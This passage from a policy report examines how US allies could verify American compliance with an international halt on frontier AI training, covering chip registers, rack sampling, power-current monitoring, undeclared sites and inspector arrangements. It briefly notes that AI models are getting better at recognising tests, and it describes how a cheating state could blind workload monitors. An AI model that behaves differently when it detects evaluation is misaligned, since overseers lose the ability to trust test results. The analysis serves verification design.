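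The act also forbids anyone to send samples from an inspection to a laboratory outside the United States. The convention's inspectors normally try to analyse samples on site, but may send them to approved laboratories elsewhere if necessary. Supporters of the American rule wanted to keep foreign laboratories from learning trade or military secrets. Approved laboratories in the United States could still do the analysis, but if the United States were the suspect, the evidence could not leave the country. A similar rule in a halt might let inspectors read a data centre's training records but not take copies home, so experts in London or Tokyo could not check the inspectors' conclusions.

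These exemptions also weaken the convention in other countries. If an American president can refuse an inspection on security grounds, China or Russia can ask for the same right. The United States would then find it harder to insist on inspecting a suspicious site in either country.

The president's power remained largely untested in the convention's first 25 years, because no member demanded a challenge inspection anywhere. The United States proved that it had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, but nobody tested whether it would let inspectors look for undeclared ones. In a halt, allies would worry mostly about what the United States had not declared.

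### The biological inspections that Washington rejected

In 1995 negotiators began drafting a protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. By 2001 they had a text of about 200 pages. Under it, members would declare their main biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories, some of which would be chosen at random for visits. A member that accused another of breaking the convention could request an investigation.

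On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that redrafting would not make it acceptable. He argued that the inspections would not catch countries determined to cheat but would put American defence and business secrets at risk. Britain and other European allies had supported the protocol but could not persuade Washington to continue, and the negotiations collapsed.

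The American argument about cheating had some merit. A factory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or anthrax, and a small laboratory can clean up before visitors arrive. The protocol might therefore expose honest countries' secrets while revealing very little about cheats. Supporters replied that the protocol could be useful without catching every cheat. Declarations and visits would make a secret programme harder to run, and governments could check reports from spies and defectors against what was declared and seen.

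The United States also had secret biodefence projects at the time, some of which it might have had to declare. These projects may have influenced the decision, but American drug companies and defence officials had been resisting intrusive visits for years. Allied governments could not tell how much each reason mattered because they did not know what the United States would have had to reveal.

American officials could easily make Mahley's argument against inspections under an AI halt. The argument would be strongest for research that needs only a few chips and much weaker for large training runs. The United States could therefore reasonably resist unlimited searches for small experiments, but it would have less excuse for refusing to let inspectors examine its largest computers.

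The United States has been more open about active military programmes when a rival has opened its own in return. Under the New START treaty, which came into force in 2011, Russia and the United States could each inspect the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases up to 18 times a year. They carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped the visits in 2020. American leaders accepted Russian inspectors because they wanted to see Russian weapons. In a halt without China, the allies would be asking for similar access but could offer only their own laboratories and data centres, which Washington has much less reason to fear.

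## What would the United States have to show its allies?

To keep its allies in a halt, the United States would have to declare all its AI chips, including those of its armed forces and intelligence agencies, and let inspectors check what the chips were doing. It would also have to accept searches for undeclared sites, let its researchers speak to inspectors and account for models its companies had never released. Much of this could start now, with inspectors, cameras and sales records. But there is no known way to reliably detect a small team testing new training methods on a few chips.

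The measures have to work together because a government that cheats will choose the kind of forbidden work inspectors are least likely to catch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a survey led by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, treats a system's overall chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance at its weakest point. If inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden training at declared sites but only 30% of hidden data centres, a careful cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the allies would have about a 30% chance of catching it.

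### Declaring every chip

MIRI's draft gives each state 120 days to hand over a register of every group of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues want the register to list the chips' location, type, number and any serial numbers, and how they are connected. The state updates the register at least every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until their destruction is certified. Otherwise a government could report 100,000 working chips as scrap and move them to a secret site.

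The register would have to cover military and intelligence sites, because the halt would bind them too. Inspectors would compare it with records that the United States does not control, such as the delivery records of South Korean memory manufacturers. Each H100 contains five working stacks of fast memory. Suppose the manufacturers delivered five million stacks for H100s, enough for a million chips, but American declarations and exports account for only 880,000. Faulty parts and spares might explain 20,000 of the missing chips. Inspectors would want to know where the other 100,000 were, because they would be enough for the fast training run described earlier.

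This comparison could reveal a large stock of hidden chips but would miss one smaller than the ordinary errors in the records. Sales records offer more detailed leads. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, so the files of Nvidia and of server makers such as Dell should contain evidence of those purchases. Inspectors could check samples of these files instead of reading them all, which would expose less of the companies' other business.

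*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because new training methods let many sites train a model together. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready for use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and seals would have to cover the time between visits.

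Chips that reported their own location would need fewer visits. Each chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its signals, and today's chips are probably not secure enough to prevent that.

An enemy could use a full register as a list of targets. The RAND survey notes that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite a similar risk. For its most sensitive sites, Washington could hand over encrypted entries and unlock an entry only when inspectors picked it at random or asked about that site. If inspectors took a digital fingerprint of each entry at the start, they could tell whether anyone had changed it since.

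### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the operator of each site to account for its chip-hours. If permitted work accounts for nearly all of them, too few remain for a forbidden training run. At a large site, however, confirming 99% may not be enough. A site with 100,000 H100s supplies 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and 1% of that equals 1,000 chips running full time, which could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

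An operator that cheated would also falsify its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, recording the time, and reducing the data to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. If inspectors later ask what the site was doing on a certain afternoon, the operator has to produce work that matches the fingerprints from that afternoon. The operator could still lie when the data is captured, but it could not change its account of the work afterwards.

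Inspectors can also test the records by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of work to see whether the results match. They would need computers that both sides trusted. In one arrangement, the inspectors run the computers in an inner room while the Americans control an outer room and check everything that leaves. The inspectors might take away only "match" or "no match", so they would not learn how a company's model works. The RAND survey warns that a clever operator might fake results without doing the work, and that researchers still need better tests for such fakes.

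Inspectors could check a random sample of racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, rather than every one. Suppose 2% of the racks are running forbidden work. One random check has a 98% chance of missing them. The chance that 150 independent checks all miss them is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so the checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the share of racks doing forbidden work. The table applies this to Colossus 2, which is due to have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

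| Chips doing forbidden work | Share of the site | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding some |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7% | About 40 |
| 20,000 | 1.4% | About 210 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | About 4,200 |

Sampling therefore works well against the large projects that allies fear most. However, the operator must not know which racks inspectors will choose, and inspectors must be able to recognise forbidden work. If they recognised it in only half of the checks that encountered it, they would need about 300 checks instead of 150. They would also have to choose times at random, because a cheat could run forbidden work on every rack for only half an hour a day. Inspectors draw the racks from the declared list, so no number of checks would reveal an undeclared site.

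Electrical sensors could monitor the chips between checks. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software trained on the current patterns of the chip when it was idle or running a model to answer questions raised an alarm when the current fit neither pattern. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

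The test used a small model on a single chip, and nobody tried to adapt the disguises to beat the software. It produced one false alarm, which is too few to establish a rate. If that rate held, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, but inspectors could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run would set off many at once.

The recording of permitted work used to set the software's alarm level is a more serious weakness, because a cheat could secretly train a model while inspectors were recording. Kimpson found that adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work made the software miss one kind of hidden training completely. The software still raised no alarm on permitted work, so nothing would have warned the inspectors, who would therefore have to control the recording themselves. Software that learns from examples of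 training can miss disguises it has not seen before. Kimpson reports that two such systems, built by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but detection by one of them fell as low as 43% for an unfamiliar disguise.

A cruder method needs no access to a company's code. Chips training one model together must exchange far more data than chips answering questions. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections only within groups of, say, 128 chips and require slow ones between groups. The operator could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a model across the whole site. One group working alone would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about three weeks to pass the draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, so inspectors would still need other checks.

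None of these methods can show whether an existing model is doing AI research or ordinary work for customers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that software could scan users' questions and the model's answers, or researchers' code, and report to inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. AI companies already scan for other kinds of misuse, so they could add AI research fairly easily. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covers everything would be much harder, and customers would worry about their secrets. Inspectors could instead allow only approved models, but nobody can yet show reliably that a capable model cannot do AI research.

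The RAND survey expects that states could get around most of the technical methods until researchers have done much more to develop them and test them against attempts to defeat them. In the meantime, MIRI's draft would require owners to switch off any group of chips that inspectors cannot confirm is doing permitted work, and inspectors would check that it stays off. This rule would be expensive for American companies, giving them a strong reason to help make the other checks work.

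### Searching for undeclared sites

Checking declared sites is easier than finding undeclared ones. MIRI's appendix on locating chips sets deadlines for finding groups of chips of different sizes, starting with the largest. The table compares each deadline with the time that group would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the training speed used earlier. It also gives the appendix's assessment of two search methods.

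| H100-equivalents | Deadline | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Satellites | Electricity data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 7 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 3 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 1 month | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | 9 to 10 months | Not useful | Not useful |
| 16 | Year 2 | 5 years | Not useful | Not useful |

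The deadlines roughly follow how quickly each group of chips could be used to break the rules. Below 10,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would depend mostly on sales records and informants. The draft requires states to register all groups above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, but the appendix allows two years to track down the smallest. During those two years, allies could not expect the register to be complete.

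Inspectors can use electricity data to list suspected sites, because AI data centres tend to draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do the same. The United States had 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, and any of the larger ones could use as much power as a hidden AI project. Inspectors would have to go inside to tell them apart. American utilities would first need to hand over the data, but Scher and colleagues consider it less sensitive than most intelligence and therefore easier to share.

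A determined government might hide a data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents there, but only under demanding conditions. Allies would have their best chance of noticing during construction, by watching the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. A data centre in a mine or an ordinary-looking factory would be easier to build in secret, though perhaps easier to find once running.

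Allies would also have to look for secret American research outside the United States. In a post about countries that stay outside a halt, MIRI warns that members might secretly move research there. An American agency could use a front company to rent chips in such a country, and those chips would not appear on any American register. The draft forbids members to fund or assist banned research anywhere, but inspectors would have no right to enter the country. Allies would need intelligence and export records to discover the research.

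Under the draft, each state may use its own satellites and other lawful means of gathering intelligence. The others promise not to interfere with these methods or hide anything they would reveal. Disguising a data centre's cooling equipment would therefore be a breach in itself, so an ally could complain about it without having to prove that anyone had trained a model.

The draft provides for inspections on demand when a search produces a credible lead. The suspected country must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime others may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. A day's warning would help a large AI project less than a germ laboratory, because the hardware would be hard to move in time. A hundred thousand H100s fill about 12,500 servers, each weighing around 130 kilograms. The operators could erase the evidence of what the chips had been doing, but inspectors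 would still find chips that the government had left off the register. A project with 1,000 chips has only 125 servers, which the operators could remove in a few lorries if nobody was watching the gates.

The draft's inspection rules have two large defects for America's allies. Every member of the Executive Council must approve an inspection, so the United States could veto one on its own territory. The draft also says no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. If electricity records pointed to 100 equally suspicious buildings and one contained a secret project, 20 inspections would have a one-in-five chance of finding it. Allies would need a right to inspections that the United States could not block, and a limit that rose with the number of credible leads.

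### Looking inside classified sites

Inspectors can examine a secret site without learning all its secrets through *managed access*, in which the two sides first agree on a narrow question. At the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah, inspectors might ask whether the building contains AI chips and, if so, whether anyone could be using them to train a forbidden model. American staff would cover screens and labels and lock away documents before the visit. The inspectors would choose racks at random from a floor plan, and the staff would open them.

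The sampling arithmetic from declared sites applies here. If 2% of the racks held AI chips, inspectors who sampled 150 racks would have a 95% chance of finding some. In a building with enough power for 40,000 H100s, 2% would be about 800 chips. The inspectors would also have to confirm that the floor plan left nothing out. The RAND survey suggests doing this as nuclear inspectors do, by checking a building's design, partly during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. That would work better for new sites than for old ones.

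The United States could make these visits much easier by keeping AI chips out of its most secret buildings. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that no AI chips were there, without learning what the other computers did. Agencies could still run existing AI models at less sensitive sites, though they would lose some convenience and security. Allies could treat the agencies' willingness to accept that loss as some evidence of U.S. commitment to the halt.

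Where AI chips had to stay, inspectors could insist on slow connections between them and put electrical sensors outside the locked rooms. Both sides would have to examine the sensors, since the Americans would fear hidden microphones and the inspectors would fear tampering. Even a sensor that nobody had tampered with would reveal roughly how much computing an agency did and when. A foreign government might infer from a sudden rise in an intelligence agency's computing that a crisis was coming, so the sensors should report only whether the chips had stayed within the rules.

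The nuclear weapons laboratories would be harder to check. A supercomputer like El Capitan needs fast connections between its processors to simulate an explosion, so slowing the connections would ruin its lawful work. Inspectors could not rerun samples of that work without seeing weapons secrets. They could record the current during an approved simulation and watch for changes, but they would have to trust the laboratory that it was a simulation. Kimpson's experiment showed how badly a false recording can mislead the software. Unless someone cleared to see nuclear secrets checked these machines, allies would have to accept more doubt about them than about others.

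MIRI's draft allows lighter rules for sensitive sites, with more automatic instruments and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal rules might make the agreement seem unfair. Escorted visits and chip counts could begin now, but the instruments are not ready, so relying on them instead would mean weak checks where a government could most easily hide something.

### Asking the people who would know

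People can reveal violations that instruments would miss, including research on a handful of chips. Under the draft, American and Chinese interviewers would question researchers who used to do work that the halt forbids, and would track where they work. An interviewer might ask why a leading expert on training methods had left a company for an unnamed government contractor. The researcher's own government could observe the interview to prevent misconduct. But an American researcher would hardly admit to secret work in front of an American official, so an ally should ask for private interviews.

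Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project if more people know about it. The published list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 people, not counting those at Microsoft, and Google's list for Gemini has 1,254. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 94%. If AI did most of the work and only 30 people knew, the chance would fall to 26%. A government would also choose loyal people and watch them closely, so both percentages are probably too high.

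Good rules can make reporting safer. The RAND survey suggests that inspectors regularly meet employees in person. If everyone at a company attends, nobody attracts suspicion by going. The survey also suggests showing employees some of what their employer has declared, since they may be the only ones able to notice what is missing. Inspectors could keep to an agreed list of narrow questions, so that a researcher could report a secret training run without revealing how the company's models work.

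The draft forbids governments from prosecuting, dismissing or threatening people who report violations in good faith, and cancels any private agreement that would keep them silent. These protections would do little for employees of secret American programmes unless Congress changed the secrecy laws. An ally should therefore ask for an act of Congress under which it is not a crime to give the inspectors classified information about forbidden AI work.

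Inspectors could also work inside the companies full time. American nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and METR's staff at Anthropic already do something similar by invitation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes a cheaper measure, in which at least five employees from different parts of an organisation regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. According to the paper, this would be ineffective against a highly competent cheat. Lie detectors would not solve the problem either. The CIA and the National Security Agency use them on their staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable.

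The paper also proposes that leaders publicly tell officials to report forbidden work, even if a superior ordered it. In 1973, CIA director James Schlesinger gave his staff a similar order about activities outside the agency's charter, but the shellfish toxin in its laboratory stayed hidden for another two years. Such an order might work better if people could report to someone outside their own agency.

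Interviews and protected reporting channels could start quickly because they need no new technology. But a lack of reports is hard to interpret, because there may be nothing to report, or the few people who know may be keeping quiet out of loyalty or fear. An ally should give a year without reports much less weight than a year of clean checks at data centres.

### Accounting for unreleased models

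MIRI's draft lets inspectors obtain copies of new models from monitored training runs, and test new models of any size that a state declares. It has no similar rule for the larger models that existed before the halt. For an earlier stage on the way to a halt, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could confidentially tell each other every year about their most important AI systems. Each would describe the systems' purpose and abilities, and what computers they run on and where, but would not hand over the weights. America's allies could ask for the same information.

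An inventory would list every model above an agreed size, whether a company, a laboratory or an intelligence agency held it. Inspectors would take a digital fingerprint of each model's weights, which would not reveal how the model worked. The owner would then encrypt the copies of unreleased models, with one key for the United States and another for the inspectors, so that neither could open a copy alone. This would need only ordinary encryption and could start as soon as the parties agreed. If the halt ended, the owners would get their models back.

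Sealed custody can show that nobody has used or changed the stored copy of a model, but not that no other copy exists. Changing a single weight in a hidden copy would give it a different fingerprint, so inspectors searching for a match would miss it. They could also compare the inventory with records of past training to look for signs of a missing model, but they could easily miss one. For example, an official could describe its training as a series of failed experiments.

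A hidden copy of a model is most dangerous when a government can run it on a large scale. Running one copy takes only a few chips, but running thousands together on AI research would take a large data centre. Chip checks might find that data centre even if the inventory had missed the model. A few officials using one copy to plan cyberattacks would probably escape notice. They would be breaking the custody rules, but that alone would not make AI more capable.

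Inspectors could also test the models people were using. If a model had improved more than the permitted training could explain, someone might have applied forbidden research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how hard it is to ensure that inspectors receive the right model and that neither side learns the other's secrets during the test. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and researchers cannot predict very accurately how capable a given amount of training will make a model. A surprising result would therefore justify more questions but would not prove cheating. Inspectors would also never receive a model that officials used in secret.

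### A minimum package and a fuller one

Some of these measures could start when the halt does, while others need years of development or much more intrusion. A reasonable minimum would use the methods that work today and give the allies enough legal rights to rely on them. A fuller package would add continuous monitoring and closer checks on research.

| | Minimum package | What a fuller package adds |
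|---|---|---|
| Chips and sites | A register of all sites, checked by counting and against foreign suppliers' records | Tracking of every new chip from factory to destruction |
| Use of declared chips | Resident inspectors, cameras, accounts of chip-hours and slow connections, with a duty to switch off chips that inspectors cannot check | Fingerprints of all data traffic, random re-running of work, electrical sensors and scans for forbidden research |
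| Undeclared sites | Satellites, intelligence and inspections that Washington cannot veto | Electricity data for the whole country and enough inspections to follow every good lead |
| Classified computing | Escorted chip counts, with no AI chips in the most secret buildings where possible | Jointly examined sensors that report only whether the site is keeping the rules |
| People | Private interviews and a reporting channel that American law protects | Inspectors inside companies and agencies, and automated review of research code |
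| Unreleased models | An inventory, fingerprints and sealed copies | Regular tests for unexplained improvement |

Both packages would have to give allies the register and the inspectors' findings. MIRI's draft guarantees the technical body's full information only to the United States and China. Under that draft, Britain or Japan could join a halt with excellent inspections and still learn little about what the inspectors found.

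The fuller package could not be ready at once. Precise electrical monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. States could start with the minimum package and add to it, as long as they agreed beforehand that the United States would accept new devices once the devices passed their tests.

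The minimum package should make a large hidden project fairly risky, because the government would have to either keep tens of thousands of chips out of suppliers' records or use them at a declared site that inspectors monitor. If, purely for illustration, the package had a 60% chance of catching such a project within a year, an ally that initially saw a 30% chance of one would lower its estimate to about 15% after a year in which nothing was found. That is below the 20% limit in the earlier example. If the fuller package had a 90% chance of catching the project, the estimate would fall to about 4%. Most of the remaining doubt would concern weapons laboratories, sites with about 1,000 chips and existing models secretly used for AI research.

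Neither package would do much about research that needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. A team doing such work could stay below the draft's 16-chip limit, and inspectors would have no right to examine its hardware. Only an informant, a spy or a careless researcher would be likely to reveal the work. If inspectors had a 5% chance of catching the team each year, a year in which they found nothing would lower an ally's estimate of the chance that such work was happening from 30% to 29%.

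An ally might still accept that doubt, because a new method does limited harm until someone uses it to train a powerful model. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips. The draft also allows only approved methods in training runs above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors would read the training code. A government that secretly discovered a better method could not use it at a declared site without revealing it. It would need a hidden site or have to wait until the halt ended.

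In the earlier example, checks on larger sites reduce what the ally would lose if secret research were going on. If they cut that loss from 4 to 1, the ally could tolerate up to a 50% chance of cheating, so a 29% chance would be acceptable. But this holds only while powerful AI needs large amounts of computing. If a secret team found a way to train it on a few hundred chips, the loss would rise back towards 4, the limit would fall back towards 20%, and neither package would be likely to warn the ally in time.

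## Who would do the checking, and would Washington accept it?

An ally would get the most reliable protection from an inspectorate that included its own people and reported to every member of the halt. Washington is far from accepting one. By late November 2026 the Trump administration and China had agreed to discuss AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans in charge of major military operations, but the administration had not accepted any limit on AI training or any foreign inspectors.

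### Can an ally rely on Chinese inspectors?

MIRI's draft relies heavily on the two leading powers to watch each other. It gives what Scher and colleagues call "special consideration" to their independent efforts to verify compliance. China would have good reason to search hard, because it would probably lose more than anyone else if the United States cheated. It has its own satellites and spies, and it doesn't depend on American troops, so it would not overlook a violation to protect an alliance.

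But China might keep quiet about a secret American project in return for concessions on tariffs or Taiwan. Rivals have kept each other's secrets before. During the Korean War, American officials knew from intercepted radio traffic that Soviet pilots were secretly fighting American ones, but they kept quiet because they feared the public would demand a wider war.

If inspectors might not report the cheating they find, most of the benefit of good inspections can be lost. In the earlier example, a clean year under inspections that caught 80% of cheating lowered an ally's estimate from 30% to 8%. If Chinese inspectors caught just as much but told the ally only half the time, its estimate would fall only to about 20%, its limit for staying in the halt. Adding independent allied inspectors who caught just 30% of cheating, but always reported it, would lower the estimate to about 15%.

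The United States and China could also hurt their allies openly, by agreeing to raise the training limits. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the limits after the agreement took effect, and want changes to need approval from only a few governments so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Higher limits would mostly help the countries with the most chips, while smaller members might already have closed their laboratories.

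MIRI compares the halt to wartime coalitions of rivals against a common enemy, such as the Allies in the Second World War. That example should also worry an ally, because the United States and Britain hid the Manhattan Project from the Soviet Union while all three were fighting Germany. MIRI observes that "coalitions only last so long as their threat does" and that members often plan for what comes afterwards. A secret AI project could be one way to do that during a halt.

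An ally should therefore treat Chinese inspections as useful but insufficient. The draft already requires an American and a Chinese inspector to approve the larger permitted training runs, and the parties could add a third inspector from another member. Scher and colleagues also expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the Executive Council. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have a strong claim to seats because of what they supply to the chip industry.

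### The other possible inspectors

An international body would be best at getting findings to every member. The IAEA employs inspectors from many countries, and its board can act by majority vote, as it did in February 2006 when it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council. The council in MIRI's draft needs consensus, so the United States could block a similar report about itself. Even the IAEA's reports end up at the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Governments can also refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the agency's most experienced ones.

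The United States already lets foreign officials examine its work in one sensitive field, the fight against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force sends specialists from other governments to assess how well a country is doing. Its 2016 report on the United States criticised the lack of information about who really owned American companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from the law in 2025. The reviewers got Washington to act but could not make the change last. Examining laws and interviewing officials, as they did, is also much less intrusive than searching a data centre.

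In a coalition that started without China, the allies would be the only outside inspectors. Their inspectors would have an interest in finding a violation, since their countries would have halted AI work, but they would also have a reason to stay quiet about one, because their governments rely on American protection. One remedy is to let inspectors publish a finding without their governments' approval.

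Allies have inspected one another before. Under agreements signed in 1954, seven West European states set up an agency to check limits on each other's weapons, including West Germany's promise not to make nuclear, biological or chemical ones. But the agency's powers covered only the European mainland, which left out Britain's forces at home, and France never let it inspect French nuclear weapons. The group's two strongest military powers thus avoided the most sensitive checks. In an AI halt, America's allies would be asking the strongest member of their coalition to accept the closest inspection.

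American self-reporting would be the easiest arrangement for Washington to accept and the least useful to an ally. The State Department reports to Congress every year on whether countries are keeping their arms control agreements, and regularly finds that the United States is. That may be true, but a government that had interpreted a limit too narrowly would also report that it was complying. Detailed declarations would still help, because insiders and foreign intelligence agencies could check them against what they knew.

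| Who checks | Reason to search hard | Who would learn of a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | It could lose most from American cheating | Beijing, which might not tell the allies | It could trade its silence for concessions |
| An international body | Finding violations is its job | Every member, if the rules require it | Leading states may be able to block it |
| Allies | Their own laboratories would be closed | Allied governments | They depend on American protection |
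| The United States | American law, if Congress requires it | Anyone Washington chose to tell | The suspect would be investigating itself |

### What could bind Washington besides inspections?

Wagman argues that since perfect verification is impossible, the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Inspections make cheating easier to detect, and Congress could punish it by passing a criminal law that applied to officials as well as companies. Congress did something similar in 1990, when it made developing biological weapons a crime punishable by up to life in prison.

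Criminal laws bind a government less firmly when its own lawyers decide what those laws mean. American law makes torture abroad a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In August 2002 the Justice Department secretly advised that the harsh methods the CIA planned to use on prisoners were not torture. The department later said that it would not prosecute interrogators who had relied on its advice in good faith. Government lawyers could similarly declare in a secret opinion that a forbidden training run was defensive research, and the president could pardon anyone who took part. Congress could reduce the risk from secret opinions by making any legal opinion about the halt invalid until its committees and the inspectors had received it.

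Congress could also require the president to certify every year that no agency was doing forbidden work. Existing rules on secret programmes let officials confine the most sensitive details to a few legislators, so a useful law would have to give the full report to every member of the relevant committees. Allies would probably see only a public summary. But officials who signed a false statement to Congress would risk prosecution, and a later administration might want to expose them.

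The president could join a halt through a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, or through an executive agreement, which may need no vote. A treaty would show an ally that support for the halt extended beyond one president and party, but it would be harder to get. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty banning nuclear tests, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier. A third option is an agreement that both houses of Congress approve by ordinary majorities.

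Even a treaty might not outlast the president who signed it. In his first term Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the Senate had never approved, and from two treaties that the Senate had approved. One was the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. European allies wanted the United States to stay in it, and Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal. In May 2020 the administration gave notice without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. Congress has since forbidden the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could protect a halt in the same way, but nobody has tested such a restriction in court.

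The 12 months' notice in MIRI's draft would help only if the ban and the inspections continued until the last day. Once free of the halt, the United States could use the full Colossus 2 site to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days, at the training speed used earlier in this report. An ally that had dispersed its researchers would need much longer to restart, so it would have to begin preparing as soon as Washington gave notice.

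Allied staff stationed at American sites could give earlier warning of trouble, because they might notice things that visiting inspectors would miss, such as a newly locked room. Canadian officers have worked inside the joint American and Canadian air defence command since the 1950s, and its deputy commander is normally a Canadian. Washington can therefore trust some allies with very sensitive information. Stationing German or Japanese staff would be harder, because their countries are outside the close intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Staff who stayed for years might become too friendly with their hosts, so their governments should rotate them.

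### Could allies retaliate through the chip supply chain?

The allies' best means of pressure is their control of lithography machines, chemicals and memory. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) consider four futures, which differ in how fast AI advances and how far the best models lead cheap alternatives. They conclude that control of a bottleneck in the supply chain is valuable in almost all of them. It matters most when progress is fast and the gap is large, because the United States then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems to itself.

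Their argument concerns access to American models. The same leverage would be weak against a hidden project that already had its chips, even though chips sometimes fail. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 220 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days. At that rate, the earlier example's fast training run on 100,000 chips would have about 3,600 failures in five months. Even if every failure destroyed a chip, the project would lose less than 4% of its chips.

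A ban on deliveries would hurt the rest of the American AI industry more, because companies would still need new chips to serve their customers during a halt. But Washington could retaliate. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and American export rules can cover foreign products made with American technology. South Korea and Taiwan also rely on American military support against hostile neighbours.

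Allies could use their position more effectively by making deliveries depend on inspections from the start. South Korea might release each batch of memory only after inspectors had accounted for the chips that used the previous one. The Netherlands might make maintenance of lithography machines conditional on continued access to American data centres. If the United States refused inspections, supplies would be interrupted under a rule it had already accepted, and no ally would have to decide alone to punish its protector. This would not expose chips hidden before the halt, but it would make it harder for the United States to gradually stop cooperating with inspections later.

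### American objections to outside inspectors

American officials would have good reason to fear leaks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could reveal sensitive information. A halt would also make stolen model weights more valuable, because a stolen model could remain among the best in the world for years instead of soon falling behind newer ones. The Americans would have a specific reason to worry about allies, since Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, came to the Manhattan Project with the British team.

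These dangers justify managed access rather than refusing to admit inspectors. The United States could also help vet the inspectors, a job it largely left to the British in Fuchs's case.

A more basic objection is that a halt would give up the American lead over China. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of their plan. In September, Trump resisted calls for a slowdown because it would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

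This objection is strongest against a halt that excludes China. If China also stopped, the United States could keep using its best existing models, although it would lose much of the benefit of having more chips. Either way, this is an argument against joining a halt. Once Washington had promised to stop, it would lose its lead because of inspections only if it had been planning to extend that lead in secret.

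Some Americans would object that foreign inspectors should not enter private property in the United States. The Constitution protects companies against unreasonable searches, but when Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it let officials obtain a warrant if a company refused to admit inspectors. Americans would also gain the right to inspect data centres in Britain, Germany or Japan. The sovereignty objection is stronger if inspectors can order an American company to shut down than if they can only examine its chips and report what they find.

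Washington might also conclude that its allies would accept any inspectors it accepted. Scher and colleagues expect an American and Chinese coalition to attract nearly every other country, even reluctant ones. They suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions if necessary. Most allies probably would sign, but the plan also needs intelligence and police agencies throughout the coalition to search for chips, and reluctant members might search half-heartedly. The offer of access to AI would also be less attractive after the American cut-off in June 2026.

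### What the administration said in late 2026

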